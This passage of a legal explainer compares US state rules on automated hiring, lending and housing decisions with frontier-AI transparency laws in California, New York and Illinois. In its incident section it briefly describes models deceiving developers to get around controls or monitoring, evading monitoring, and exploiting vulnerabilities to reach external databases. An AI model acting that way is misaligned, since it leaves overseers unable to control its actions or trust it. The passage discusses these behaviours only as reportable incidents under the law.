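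The same draft treated a deployer as noncompliant if it could not explain how its tool had influenced the decision. This would have burdened businesses whose models give accurate scores that nobody can explain, because each rejection would have been a separate failure to comply.

The drafts also required a business to name each source of its data, including individual data brokers, courts, schools and former employers. The October version presumed that a deployer knows where its vendors' information comes from. Crenshaw argued that high-volume businesses may find this impossible, and that categories such as "public records" should be enough. A lender that buys data from an aggregator does face this difficulty, but a person who finds a false eviction record has to know which company is passing it on to stop the error from recurring, and the label "public records" does not identify that company.

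Some businesses already send similar letters under federal law. In one of the August examples, an employer chooses 10 interviewees from 87 applicants using a tool that draws on reports from a background-check company. Federal credit-reporting law requires the employer to notify the other 77, and the same notice could meet Colorado's requirement if the employer added instructions for requesting more information and exercising rights under the act.

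### Correcting data and asking for a human

People have rights to correction and human review only after an adverse outcome. They can then ask for the personal data used in the decision and have factual errors corrected, but they cannot demand correction of opinions, predictions, scores or protected evaluations. For example, an applicant can correct a wrong employment date but not the low score that came from it.

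The August draft let the person ask for reconsideration, which meant the business had to make the decision again with the correct data and send the person the result. If the business had got the data from someone else and had no documents to support it, the person's word was enough to establish the error. Where possible, the business also had to suspend the adverse outcome until it had corrected the data.

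The October draft required a business to disclose the final rank, score or prediction on request, even though the person could not have it corrected. Crenshaw warned that people could use disclosed scores to figure out how a proprietary model works. The draft also gave a business 15 days to list every third party holding relevant data that the business did not possess or control. The Chamber asked for 45 days.

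The act's other right is "meaningful human review" of the decision, "to the extent commercially reasonable". The reviewer must have authority to change the decision, be trained for the task, consider the available relevant primary evidence, and understand the tool's purpose, limitations and main factors. The reviewer must not default to the tool's output.

The statute does not define "commercially reasonable". The Colorado Department of Law's August draft listed seven factors: the type of review, the size of the harm, whether the harm is reversible, the value of looking at the evidence, the business's size and capacity, the cost and feasibility of the review, and the availability of qualified reviewers. The draft required the business to prove with specific evidence that a review was unreasonable. It presumed that review was reasonable for a severe and irreversible denial of a basic human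 need, unless review was technically or financially impossible or could not change the outcome. The draft's examples treated housing as a basic need but did not address jobs, so it was unclear whether the presumption applied to hiring.

The examples show how much a review could vary. In one, a property manager declines to renew a lease because of recorded violations, and the reviewer has to consider the tenant's evidence of having been cleared of them. In another, a shop refuses a customer its credit card, and the reviewer can stop after checking that the software worked properly and that the customer's credit score was below the threshold. This second review hardly fits the statute's requirement that a reviewer consider relevant, available primary evidence, and it would not help a customer whose score is low because of somebody else's debt.

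The draft barred ADMT from assisting in the review. Staney quotes the adopted rules as similarly providing that AI "may not assist". The bar presumably stops a reviewer from using a second program to check the first. It probably still lets the business fix a malfunctioning tool and run it again, since the August draft allowed this. The bar makes review expensive for an employer with thousands of rejected applicants, so disputes about commercial reasonableness are likely to concentrate in such cases.

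Under the adopted rules, a business has 10 days to confirm a request for review and 45 days to complete the review. A person who asks for more information about the tool must get an answer within 15 days.

For at least three years after each consequential decision, a deployer must keep the records reasonably necessary to show compliance. These can include the tool's version number and change logs. The August draft added records of each human review, including the reviewer's identity and training, the times of the review, the evidence available and a written justification for the result.

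### One recruiter under both laws

Suppose an employer has 200 applicants from both states for one job. Software ranks them all. A recruiter reads the ranking, opens the top 20 files, and hires one person.

Colorado's law almost certainly covers the tool's use on the 180 applicants whose files the recruiter didn't open. The ranking determined which files the recruiter opened, and the employer can't rebut the presumption by showing that it reviewed these applicants independently. The employer was required to post a notice beforehand, and it must send each of these applicants a disclosure within 30 days.

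The 19 applicants whom the recruiter read about and rejected are in a different position, although the presumption still applies to them because the recruiter had seen the ranking. Staney describes a similar example from the adopted rules, in which a hiring manager interviews every candidate, examines work samples and also looks at an AI score. The rules presume that the score materially influenced the decision. The manager can probably rebut this with evidence of the review, but a manager who hires the top name on the list without looking at anything else cannot.

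California's rules probably do not cover the 20 applicants whose files the recruiter opened, if the recruiter's review meets the state's test for human involvement. On a plain reading, the software rejected the other 180, as it did the unread applicants in the earlier California example. The employer could argue that the recruiter considered the whole ranking and could have opened any file, but the recruiter looked at no information about these applicants beyond the ranking.

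The laws differ more clearly if the recruiter opens all 200 files with the ranking alongside. California's rules then don't apply, as long as the recruiter really analyzes each file. Colorado's presumption still applies, and the employer needs proof that the recruiter had enough time and used it. Reviewing 200 files at three minutes each takes ten hours, and the employer bought the software to avoid that work. Colorado's notice is also due before the employer knows how careful the recruiter will be, so it is sensible to post it for everyone.

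The wider differences between the two laws are these:

| | California | Colorado |
|---|---|---|
| Who must comply | For-profit businesses above the CCPA's thresholds | Businesses of any size, and nonprofits |
| When software counts | It replaces or substantially replaces human decision-making | It materially influences the decision |
| Decisions covered | Provision or denial of something in five areas | Access, eligibility, selection, pay and some pricing in seven domains |
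| Before the decision | Detailed pre-use notice | Short notice, which can be a public posting |
| After the decision | Explanation on request, whatever the outcome | Disclosure within 30 days of an adverse outcome, plus details on request |
| Refusing or contesting | Opt-out or human appeal, with wide exceptions for hiring | No opt-out; human review where commercially reasonable |
| Prior risk assessment | Required | Not required |
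| Records | Assessments kept for five years, or as long as the processing continues if longer | Compliance records kept for three years after the decision |

California's law is stricter in some respects and Colorado's in others. If software rejects a job applicant in Colorado, the applicant can ask for human review, while an applicant in California may have no right to opt out or appeal because of the hiring exceptions. But California requires the employer to weigh the tool's risks before using it, which Colorado does not.

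Colorado and California also treat correction differently. California has a general right to correct personal information, but Zweifel-Keegan notes that its ADMT regulations do not mention it, whereas Colorado ties correction to the decision itself. Colorado's act also applies to some data sets that California's ADMT rules exempt, according to the legal blog Consumer Finance Monitor (2026). A lender's data may therefore be exempt in California but covered in Colorado.

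### Connecticut's two separate parts

Connecticut's SB 5 is narrower than Colorado's act because its decision rules cover only employment, not housing or lending. SB 5's notice duties apply to tools deployed on or after October 1, 2027, nine months after Colorado's act takes effect.

The statute's notice duties apply to employers that use software in employment decisions, even if they have never trained a model. A hospital that buys a résumé ranker, for example, has notice duties but no whistleblower duties. The whistleblower duties protect employees who raise concerns about catastrophic risk at a frontier developer, and they are the only ones of the two that apply if the developer makes all its staffing decisions without software.

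A frontier developer that uses an automated tool to rank its own job applicants is subject to both sets of rules, but they apply separately. The whistleblower provisions cover the kind of concern an engineer there would raise by warning that a model could help someone make a biological weapon. A recruiter who warns that the ranking tool rejects older applicants would have to rely on other employment law for protection, because discrimination is not a catastrophic risk.

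Both parts of the act could apply to a single dismissal. If the company uses software to choose people for layoffs and the software selects the engineer, the engineer might be entitled to a notice about the software and might also have a retaliation claim. The act does not connect the two. A notice that software contributed to the choice would not show whether managers had retaliated, but it might give the engineer a reason to ask what information went into the software.

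### Illinois and other states

The employment law firm Ogletree (2026) describes Colorado's proposed rules as part of a growing trend of states regulating employers' use of AI. An earlier example is Illinois's House Bill 3773, which amended the state's Human Rights Act from January 1, 2026. Employers may not use AI that has the effect of discriminating against protected groups in recruitment, hiring, promotion, discipline or dismissal, among other decisions. They also may not use zip codes as a proxy for those groups, and must give notice that they use AI for these purposes.

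The Illinois law has no test for how much a human contributed, so it would cover the recruiter with 200 applicants whether the recruiter opened 20 files or all of them. But it applies only to AI, defined as a system that infers from its inputs how to generate outputs. It might not cover a fixed points formula, which the California and Colorado rules can both cover. An older Illinois statute, the Artificial Intelligence Video Interview Act, requires employers to explain AI analysis of recorded interviews to applicants and get their consent before using it.

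These Illinois employment rules are in separate statutes from the state's frontier law, SB 315, while Connecticut covers both subjects in one act. A frontier developer that hires in either state must follow both sets of rules.

Texas has a weaker rule on discrimination. Its Responsible Artificial Intelligence Governance Act, also in force since January 1, 2026, forbids developing or deploying AI with the intent to discriminate unlawfully, and a discriminatory effect is not enough by itself to prove that intent. A ranking tool that accidentally disadvantages a protected group could violate Illinois's law but comply with Texas's.

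Minnesota's consumer privacy act, in force since July 31, 2025, is closer to Colorado's model. If a business profiles someone for an important decision, that person can question the result, learn the reason for it, and have the decision reevaluated if it was based on inaccurate data. The act would help a rejected borrower, for example, but it does not protect people as employees or job applicants. New York City requires bias audits of some hiring software.

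## What must frontier developers publish and report?

The company that trained the model inside the Denver employer's résumé ranker must publish documents about catastrophic risk, report certain incidents to the state, and must not mislead anyone about the dangers of its models. None of these duties depends on how the ranker treats applicants.

The three acts that impose these duties, California's SB 53, New York's RAISE Act and Illinois's SB 315, share much of their wording, and their definitions of a frontier model, a catastrophic risk and a critical safety incident are almost identical. They fit the common model for frontier developers described in Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) better than the "emerging patchwork" of state AI laws described in *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law*, a law firm's summary by Levi, Ridgway and colleagues (2026). The acts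 differ mainly in their deadlines, the agency that receives the reports, and a few extra duties.

### Which companies count

Computing used to modify a model after its original training run counts toward the threshold of 10^26 operations. Under the statutory text in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), an entry in an online archive of AI laws, a developer must include the computing it uses for fine-tuning, reinforcement learning (training a model by rewarding good outputs) and other material modifications. If a company uses 8 × 10^25 operations for the original run and 3 × 10^25 for reinforcement learning, the total is 1.1 × 10^26, so the result is a frontier model even though neither stage exceeds the threshold alone.

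The laws are less clear when one company modifies another's model. A small software firm might download a frontier model whose weights (the numerical parameters that training adjusts) are public, and fine-tune it on résumés using very little computing. The fine-tuned model arguably still exceeds the computing threshold, because the original training run counts. But California and New York define a frontier developer as someone who has personally used, or intends to use, the threshold amount of computing, so the firm is probably not one. Illinois's act omits those words. It probably means the same thing, but it gives the firm less text to rely on.

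The $500 million revenue test counts revenue from all sources, not just AI, and includes the revenue of affiliates, meaning any companies under common control. A laboratory that belongs to a retail group would therefore count the group's sales. An independent startup that has raised $3 billion from investors but sold only $100 million of services would not be a large frontier developer, even if its model were the most capable on the market. The main civil penalties in all three acts apply only to large frontier developers.

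New York first defined a large developer by computing. The March 2026 amendment replaced this with California's revenue test, according to Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act to Align More Closely with California Law*. When Governor Kathy Hochul signed the original act, she objected that it imposed broad obligations "without adequate specificity", according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026). New York exempts accredited colleges and universities in the state when they do academic research on AI.

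Any fixed definition of a frontier model will become outdated. Center for Data Innovation's *AI’s Frontier Is Moving. Its Legal Definition Should Too* (2026) points out that a broad definition would burden relatively benign models. SB 53 partly addresses the risk of outdated definitions by requiring California's Department of Technology to recommend changes to them by January 1, 2027, and every year after. The department must consider whether a company can tell in advance if the act will cover it, and whether outsiders can verify the answer. Its recommendations have no effect unless the Legislature adopts them.

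### What counts as catastrophic

California, Illinois and New York define catastrophic risk in the same way, with thresholds of more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in property damage, from a single incident. Property includes intangible property, so an AI agent that stole $1.2 billion from bank accounts in one unsupervised attack would meet the definition. A fall in the value of shares does not count, even if a faulty model wiped $50 billion off its maker's stock price. If a model helped swindlers commit more than 100,000 unrelated frauds of $10,000 each, the total losses would exceed $1 billion, but no single fraud would come close to the threshold.

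The acts exclude three kinds of risk. The first is risk from information that people can already get, in substantially similar form, from a source other than a foundation model. A developer can therefore disregard textbook chemistry, but it cannot excuse a dangerous answer by showing that a competitor's chatbot gives the same one. The second is risk from lawful activity of the federal government, and the third is harm from a combination of software, if the frontier model did not materially contribute to that harm.

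### Who owes each duty, and from when

Every frontier developer must publish a basic transparency report, report incidents and refrain from false statements about catastrophic risk. Most other duties apply only to large frontier developers.

| Duty | Who owes it | California | New York | Illinois |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Frontier framework | Large only | January 1, 2026 | January 1, 2027 | January 1, 2028 |
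| Basic transparency report | Every frontier developer | January 1, 2026 | January 1, 2027 | January 1, 2027 |
| Risk summaries in that report | Large only | January 1, 2026 | January 1, 2027 | January 1, 2027 |
| Summaries of risk from internal use | Large only | January 1, 2026 | January 1, 2027 | January 1, 2027 |
| Incident reports | Every frontier developer | Within 15 days | Within 72 hours | Within 72 hours |
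| No false statements about catastrophic risk | Every frontier developer | January 1, 2026 | January 1, 2027 | January 1, 2027 |
| No false statements about following the framework | Large only | January 1, 2026 | January 1, 2027 | January 1, 2027 |
| No retaliation against safety staff | Every frontier developer | January 1, 2026 | Not in the act | January 1, 2027 |
| Anonymous internal reporting channel | Large only | January 1, 2026 | Not in the act | January 1, 2027 |
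| Disclosure statement on ownership and contacts | Large only | Not in the act | January 1, 2027 | January 1, 2027 |
| Independent audit | Large only | Not in the act | Not in the act | January 1, 2028 |

The Illinois act takes effect on January 1, 2027, and the enacted text from the Illinois General Assembly postpones only the framework and the audit. The provisions on transparency reports, internal use, false statements, incidents and whistleblowers contain no later date. In *Illinois Takes Aim at Frontier AI* (2026), written before the governor signed the bill, MS Law Group expected most operational requirements to start by 2028, while Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State-Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI* (2026) refers to "certain obligations" that start in 2028, including the audit.

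From 2027, Illinois requires a large developer's transparency report to summarize the risk assessments the developer carried out under its framework, but it doesn't require the developer to have a framework until 2028. In practice, the developer will already have a framework for California and can summarize the assessments it made under that one.

The disclosure statement resembles a business registration more than a safety document. A large frontier developer must give the state its names, addresses, contacts and major owners, and pay a share of the state's cost of administering the act. It must renew the statement every two years in New York and every year in Illinois, or sooner if the information changes materially.

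### The frontier framework

A large frontier developer must write, publish and follow a frontier framework. The framework must describe how the developer sets thresholds for dangerous capabilities, how it tests whether a model has reached one, what safeguards it then applies, and how it reviews those safeguards before releasing the model or using it extensively in-house. It must also describe how the developer uses outside evaluators and handles the risks of internal use.

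Finally, the developer must describe how it incorporates national and international standards, protects unreleased model weights from theft, responds to critical safety incidents, keeps the framework up to date, and makes sure its staff carry all this out.

A developer might decide, for example, that a model crosses a threshold if it gives people without scientific training substantial help in growing a dangerous virus. The developer might then promise not to release such a model until filters block requests for that help. The developer would choose the threshold, the test and the promise, since none of the three acts sets a threshold, prescribes a test or forbids releasing a model for being too dangerous.

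A large developer that fails to follow its framework breaks the law. New York requires slightly more of the framework than California and Illinois do. Its amending bill (New York State Senate, 2026) requires the developer to describe "in detail" how it "handles" each topic, while the other two states require only a description of how it "approaches" them. A developer that writes one framework for all three states would be wise to use New York's standard.

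Developers must review their frameworks at least once a year and can weaken them. A developer that makes a material change must publish the new version and a justification within 30 days, so the public version can be out of date until then. The acts do not require a regulator to approve the justification.

### The transparency report

A frontier developer must publish a transparency report before or when it deploys a new frontier model or a substantially modified version of an existing one. The basic report contains the developer's website, a way for people to contact the developer, the release date, the supported languages, the types of output (such as text or images), the intended uses, and any generally applicable restrictions on use.

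Large frontier developers must add summaries of their catastrophic risk assessments, the results, the extent of outside evaluators' involvement, and the other steps they took to follow the framework. Illinois requires these summaries in a machine-readable format. A developer can put all of this in a longer document, such as the system card (a technical report) that developers often publish with a new model.

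A transparency report is most likely to mention decisions about individuals where it describes the model's intended uses and the restrictions on its use. If a developer's acceptable use policy forbids all customers from rejecting job applicants without human review, the report must include that restriction because it is generally applicable. The developer doesn't have to say how it enforces the restriction or how well the model judges applicants.

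Developers also have some control over when a report is due, because the acts do not define a substantial modification. A developer's framework must explain how the developer decides that a model has changed enough to need a new report. A company that releases small updates every few weeks could set a high threshold and publish few reports, but it would have to make that threshold public.

### Models that stay inside the company

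A developer must publish a transparency report when it deploys a model, so a model that only its own staff use doesn't need one. For these internal models, a large frontier developer must send the state a summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from internal use, by default every three months. In California, the developer can choose another reasonable schedule by informing the state in writing, while in New York the regulator has to agree to it. The Illinois text is less clear, but it also seems to require the agency's agreement.

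The state's Office of Emergency Services receives these summaries confidentially, so the public does not see them. An earlier version of SB 53 would have required developers to publish their internal-use assessments, but a California Legislature bill analysis lists the removal of that requirement among the late amendments.

There are good security reasons to keep the summaries confidential, since an account of how a model might escape oversight could help someone who wanted that to happen. But confidentiality means that outsiders know least about a company's unreleased models, which can be more capable than its public ones. The summaries also cover only catastrophic risk, so the state would not learn from them if a developer used an unreleased model to rank its own job applicants.

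### Incidents and their deadlines

The acts define four kinds of critical safety incident:

1. Someone gains unauthorized access to a frontier model's weights, or alters or steals them, and this results in death or bodily injury.
2. A catastrophic risk materializes and causes harm.
3. A developer loses control of a frontier model, and this causes death or bodily injury.
4. A frontier model deceives its developer to get around controls or monitoring, in a way that shows materially increased catastrophic risk. Deception during a test designed to provoke it does not count.

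The first item is narrow. If a foreign intelligence service stole a leading model's weights and nobody was hurt, the theft alone would not be a critical safety incident under any of the three acts. Deception is the only kind of incident that developers must report before any harm occurs.

*Trust but Verify*, a Carnegie Endowment report (Ziosi et al., 2026), describes models that have exploited previously unknown software vulnerabilities and gained unauthorized access to external databases. On a plain reading, a developer need not report such a break-in unless the harm reaches the catastrophic threshold or the model also deceived the developer in the way the fourth item describes. The report says that California will have to make sure the government receives enough information about serious incidents.

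California gives a developer 15 days to report an incident after discovering it. New York and Illinois give it 72 hours from when it learns enough to reasonably believe that one has occurred. A developer that spends ten days working out how a model evaded its monitoring could meet California's deadline and miss the other two. If an incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious physical injury, all three states require the developer to tell an appropriate authority, such as the police, within 24 hours.

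Developers must send ordinary incident reports to the Office of Emergency Services in California, to a new office within the Department of Financial Services in New York, and to both the emergency management agency and the attorney general in Illinois. Members of the public can also report incidents in each state, although few are likely to have seen evidence of one.

### Whistleblowers

California and Illinois protect "covered employees", whose job is to assess, manage or address the risk of critical safety incidents. A frontier developer may not use a contract to stop such an employee from telling the authorities, or certain people inside the company, about a violation of the state's act or a specific and substantial danger from a catastrophic risk. It also may not retaliate against the employee for doing so. The employee needs only reasonable cause to believe that the violation or danger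 exists.

A large frontier developer must also give employees an anonymous internal channel for reporting concerns. It must update the reporting employee monthly on its investigation and share reports with its officers and directors every quarter, but it must withhold a report from any officer or director accused in it. Illinois's internal reporting duties closely follow California's and are new only in comparison with New York's law, although Davis Wright Tremaine lists them among Illinois's distinctive features.

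California's remedies are stronger. An employee who wins in court can recover legal fees. Once the employee shows that whistleblowing contributed to a dismissal, the developer must prove by clear and convincing evidence that it would have dismissed the employee anyway. But Illinois amended its general Whistleblower Act to protect any employee who discloses a violation of SB 315 in good faith, including people outside the safety team. In California, employees outside the safety team must rely on the state's general whistleblower law, and legislators removed contractors from SB 53's protection in late amendments.

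The RAISE Act has no whistleblower section. New York employees therefore depend on other laws.

### False statements

A frontier developer may not make a materially false or misleading statement about catastrophic risk from its models or how it manages that risk. A large frontier developer must also not mislead people about whether it follows its framework. These bans do not apply to statements made in good faith that were reasonable in the circumstances.

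The acts don't limit their ban on false statements to the documents they require, so it could apply to a blog post, an interview or testimony to legislators. But the ban covers only statements about catastrophic risk. A developer that falsely claimed its model had no racial bias would not break this rule, though it might violate consumer-protection law.

### Published frameworks and evidence of compliance

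Major developers were publishing frontier frameworks before laws required them to. In the findings of SB 53, legislators acknowledged this industry practice but said that not all of these developers gave consistent or sufficient information. The law's first effect was therefore to make voluntary promises enforceable.

Official evidence on how well developers have kept those promises will come slowly. California's Office of Emergency Services must send the governor and legislators an anonymized summary of reported incidents each year, starting on January 1, 2027. The state's attorney general must start producing a similar summary of whistleblower reports on the same day. New York's first report is due a year later and Illinois's a year after that. All three states exempt the underlying incident reports from public-records laws.

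Outsiders can compare a developer's framework with its transparency reports. If the developer promises outside testing of every model that crosses a threshold, but reports none for such a model, outsiders can ask why. The comparison is harder when the promise is vague. A developer that commits to "appropriate safeguards" can easily argue that its safeguards were appropriate, and outsiders can't see the unpublished test results that might settle the matter.

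The acts do not require a framework or a transparency report to address discrimination or the accuracy of decisions about individuals. The statutory definition of a framework covers only protocols for catastrophic risk. A developer may volunteer more, such as by including bias tests in the same system card as the required summaries, and California and Illinois encourage disclosures beyond the minimum. But an employer choosing a model for hiring can't count on finding information about bias in the developer's published documents.

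### The dispute over self-set standards

After vetoing the stricter SB 1047, Newsom convened a group of experts to design a policy for frontier models, according to the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 53* (2025). The group produced *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025), and SB 53 drew on its recommendations.

Supporters of transparency laws argue that legislators know too little to write detailed safety rules and that any such rules would fall behind the technology. John Bailey makes this case in *Regulating the Frontier* (2026), a report for the American Enterprise Institute, a think tank, and calls mandated transparency "the right starting point". Ziosi and colleagues describe a dilemma for governments, since acting early may entrench bad policies and waiting may leave people exposed to serious risks. Disclosure is meant to produce the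 evidence for better rules later. Companies, which have most of the expertise, design their own safeguards, and the government checks what they say.

*Toward a Federal Framework*, from the Center for Strategic and International Studies, finds an emerging consensus on safety frameworks in state bills, including proposals in Michigan and Massachusetts.

Critics object that the companies are still setting their own standards. Wheeler (2026), in *Why AI safety requires more than industry self-regulation*, stresses the need to ensure that AI laboratories' decisions serve the public interest. The acts give some support to this worry, because a large developer can be penalized for breaking its own framework but not for writing a weak one. The developers that make the most specific commitments therefore take on the most legal risk, and a cautious lawyer would advise a developer to make few commitments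 and keep them vague.

Competition and public criticism may instead push developers toward stricter frameworks, since customers and journalists can compare them. New York's regulator can also add reporting and publication requirements by rule. Illinois's auditors will check whether a developer complied with the act and its own framework, but the act does not require them to judge whether the framework was strict enough. California's checks are weaker still, because SB 53 gives the state no express power to inspect a model. Ziosi and colleagues, who support the law, say California needs to strengthen its capacity for evaluation.

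Howell (2026), in *Should We Regulate Frontier AI or the Sectors Using It?*, argues that managing risks in the industries that use AI matters as much as managing those of frontier models, and that developers can't do it alone. In hiring, for example, a model's developer can publish its intended uses and forbid others, but it usually won't know which applicants an employer rejected, or why.

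## When does the maker of a general-purpose model fall under the automated-decision rules?

In Colorado, whether the rules cover a model's maker depends mainly on how the company promotes the model and what its contracts allow. A company probably has no duties under the state's ADMT act if it sells a general-purpose model, never promotes it for decisions about people and doesn't know that customers use it that way. If it advertises the same model for ranking job applicants, it must document the model for the businesses that use it. In California, a company's plans for a model can matter earlier, when it trains the model on personal information.

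Most of the uncertainty concerns companies in between, such as large providers that have let customers use their models in hiring or lending if a person reviews the result. Colorado's act has no provision specifically for this arrangement.

### Who is a developer in Colorado

Under the act that the Colorado General Assembly passed, a company doing business in the state is a developer if it does any of the following:

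1. It develops covered ADMT, or sells, licenses or otherwise makes it commercially available.
2. It develops a component designed, marketed, configured, contracted or otherwise intended for use in covered ADMT.
3. It deliberately changes the purpose of an ADMT so that the ADMT becomes covered.

Item 1 is broader than it looks because a supplier's status can depend on what a customer does. ADMT is covered only when a business uses it to materially influence a consequential decision. Suppose a Denver bakery chain has an ordinary subscription to a general-purpose model. A manager pastes in 60 résumés, asks for a ranking and interviews the top ten. The model has materially influenced a hiring decision. On a literal reading, the model's maker has sold covered ADMT, even if the maker knows nothing about the bakeries.

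Many software firms use a model through an application programming interface (API), which lets one company's software send requests to another's. The model is then a component of what the firm builds. Under the rule on components, the model's maker becomes a developer only if the model was meant for covered ADMT. The act doesn't specify whose intention counts, but a related exclusion refers to the person who designed or marketed the component, which suggests that a customer's private plans are not enough to make the maker a developer.

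Item 3 is about a system's purpose. The act defines an "intentional and substantial modification" as a deliberate change that materially alters a system's intended, advertised or contracted use. A software firm makes such a change if it gives a general model two pages of instructions for scoring résumés and sells the result as a hiring tool, even if it doesn't change the model's weights. Greatly improving the accuracy of an existing hiring tool doesn't count, although the company probably has to tell its customers about the update.

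### Who escapes the definition

The bakery chain might write permanent instructions that turn its general model into a résumé ranker. That is arguably a substantial modification, but the chain does not become a developer if it uses the ranker only for internal purposes, including use by its affiliates. It is still a deployer. If it rents the ranker to a rival for use in hiring, it loses the exclusion. The act also excludes companies that develop and use ADMT solely for research, if the research involves no consequential decisions.

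A supplier can also avoid being treated as the developer when an unaffiliated company changes the product's intended use. If one company sells a model for summarizing customer calls and an unaffiliated company turns it into a tool for scoring tenants, the second company is the developer. A parent company can't rely on this exclusion when its subsidiary makes the change. The exclusion also doesn't apply if a company sold its model for tenant screening and the customer only gave more weight to rental history, because the intended use stayed the same.

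Finally, the maker of a component is not a developer if another company built the component into covered ADMT without the maker's actual knowledge. This exclusion omits the phrase "knows or reasonably should know", which the act uses in defining the product updates that a developer must announce. A provider may therefore still qualify for the exclusion even if it could have guessed from a customer's name that the customer sells hiring software.

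The act leaves open whether a salesperson's knowledge counts as the company's, and whether automated monitoring of customers' requests can give a company knowledge that none of its employees has. It also gives providers a reason not to look closely at what their customers build, even though they catch misuse by looking.

A component's maker does not become a developer just by knowing how a customer uses the component. A provider that learns from a support request that a customer uses its model to rank job applicants can no longer claim not to know, but it is a developer only if the model was also meant for that purpose.

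### What a developer must hand over

A developer of covered ADMT must make five things available to each deployer:

- a general statement of the tool's intended uses and its known harmful or inappropriate uses;
- the categories of data used to train it, including personal data, as far as the developer knows them;
- its known limitations and risks, and the circumstances in which a business should not use it;
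- instructions for using it, monitoring it and carrying out human review;
- whatever else the deployer reasonably needs for its own notices to individuals.

The developer may protect trade secrets, but it must say so if it withholds something the deployer needs for those notices. It must also announce material updates and changes in intended use within a reasonable time. Public release notes are enough if the developer tells each deployer directly that it has published them. The developer must keep the related records for at least three years.

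The Colorado Department of Law spelled out several of these items in its August draft rules. A developer would have to list the types of consequential decisions its tool is intended for and those it is unsuitable for, and state in its description of the training data whether the data included sensitive or biometric information. A developer that withheld information would have to cite its legal authority for doing so. The draft also recommended instructions, where appropriate, for working out the main factors behind a particular output. Those factors are hard to identify for a language model. A recruiter can ask the model why it ranked one applicant above another, but the factors it gives may not be the ones that produced the ranking.

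### Two provisions that fit together badly

Section 6-1-1702 contains the documentation duties and two provisions on when they apply. Under subsection (3), a developer must provide documents and update notices only if someone marketed, configured, contracted, sold or licensed the ADMT to materially influence a consequential decision. The bakery chain's supplier sold an ordinary subscription, so even if it is technically a developer, it does not have to give the chain any documents.

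Subsection (5) is less reassuring for suppliers because it applies the section to more than products created for consequential decisions. The section also applies when a developer "becomes aware" that a business is using its covered ADMT for such decisions "in a manner consistent with the intended and contracted uses".

If a provider's contract allows any lawful business use and the provider learns that a lender is scoring borrowers with its model, the lender can argue that the provider owes it documentation. Scoring borrowers is lawful, so the contract permits it, and the provider now knows about it. Courts also try not to read a statute in a way that leaves some of its words without effect, and the words about awareness would have very little effect if knowledge never mattered.

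The provider has the better argument, though not an overwhelming one. Subsection (3) contains the word "only", and people would not naturally describe permission to do anything lawful as a license to influence lending decisions. The awareness provision can still have some effect under this reading. If a provider created a general product, later signed a contract that expressly allowed lending decisions, and learned months afterwards that the lender had started making them, its duties would begin when it learned this.

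| What the provider did | Does it owe documentation in Colorado? |
|---|---|
| Sold a general model, banned consequential decisions and knew of none | No |
| Sold a general model for any lawful use, then learned that a customer scores borrowers | Probably not, but subsection (5) makes this arguable |
| Signed a contract that names résumé ranking as a use | Yes, if the customer uses the model that way |
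| Advertised the model to employers for choosing applicants | Yes, if an employer uses it that way |

Subsection (3) also refers to "a" consequential decision and does not require it to be the kind for which the developer sold the tool. A company that sells a credit-scoring tool might therefore have to give documents to an employer that misuses it for hiring. The burden would be small, because the company could send the employer the documents it already gives to lenders. Under the August draft, those documents would have to identify decisions for which the tool is not intended.

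### The exclusion for language tools

Colorado's act has a separate exclusion written with chatbots in mind. Technology that communicates with consumers in natural language, to give them information or recommendations, answer their questions or generate other content, is not ADMT if it meets both of these conditions:

1. No person contracts, advertises, markets, configures or intends it for use in a consequential decision.
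2. It is subject to an acceptable use policy that prohibits the use of its content in a consequential decision.

The law firm ZwillGen's *Colorado Pares Back Its AI Act* (2026) concludes that most general-purpose chatbots will fall outside the act on this basis if their providers configure and govern them properly. The firm advises makers of general-purpose systems to state in their marketing and contracts that they don't intend the system to assist in consequential decisions. That advice deals with the first condition, but a provider also needs the prohibition in its acceptable use policy, and a statement of intent is weaker than a ban.

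The first condition refers to intention "by a person", and that person doesn't have to be the provider. The bakery manager who asked for a ranking intended to use it in a decision about jobs. If the manager's intention counts, the chatbot was ADMT for that use, and the bakery chain can't avoid its duties as a deployer by pointing to the provider's policy, which it was breaking. This reading is more sensible because employers would otherwise benefit from violating their providers' terms.

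The exclusion also seems to cover the chat product but not the API. When hiring software sends résumés to a model and gets scores back, the model is communicating with another program, not answering an applicant's questions. A provider that sells both may therefore need a different argument for the API.

A chatbot that qualifies can still fall under Colorado's Chatbot Safety Act, which also takes effect on January 1, 2027. According to the Colorado Attorney General, that law requires operators to estimate users' ages, tell them they are talking to AI, and have procedures for responding to users at risk of suicide or self-harm.

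### What the providers' own policies permit

OpenAI, Anthropic and Google have published policies on high-stakes decisions. The versions compared here date from 2024 and 2025. Providers revise these terms, so a business should read the version that applies to its contract.

| Provider and version | Rule on decisions about people | Areas named |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI usage policies, October 2025 | No automation of high-stakes decisions in sensitive areas without human review | Includes education, housing, employment, credit, insurance, medicine and essential government services |
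| Anthropic usage policy, September 2025 | In high-risk, consumer-facing uses, a qualified professional must review the output, and the business must disclose its use of AI | Includes employment, housing, finance, insurance, health care and academic admissions |
| Google generative AI prohibited use policy, December 2024 | No automated decisions with a material detrimental effect on individual rights without human supervision in high-risk areas | Examples include employment, housing, finance, insurance, health care and social welfare |

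Anthropic's policy is the most specific about who must do the reviewing, but Anthropic said that the requirements apply to consumer-facing uses and not to dealings between businesses. A chatbot that advises a borrower directly is clearly consumer-facing. It is harder to classify a ranking of job applicants that only a recruiter sees, although the policy names résumé screening among its high-risk uses.

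All three rules allow a business to use the model's output in consequential decisions if a person reviews or supervises the result.

### Does permission with human review forfeit the exclusion?

Colorado's second condition requires a policy that prohibits the use of generated content in a consequential decision. A recruiter who reads a model's ranking, thinks about it and then rejects an applicant has still used the model's output in a consequential decision. On a plain reading, a policy that allows this does not meet the condition.

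ZwillGen notes that Colorado's act has no categorical exclusion for decisions subject to human review. Since human review doesn't automatically exempt other systems, it would be strange if it exempted a chatbot. A provider could argue that its policy bans the dangerous kind of use, and that legislators can't have meant to treat an ordinary chatbot as hiring software just because its terms mention human review. That argument has some force as policy but little support in the statutory text.

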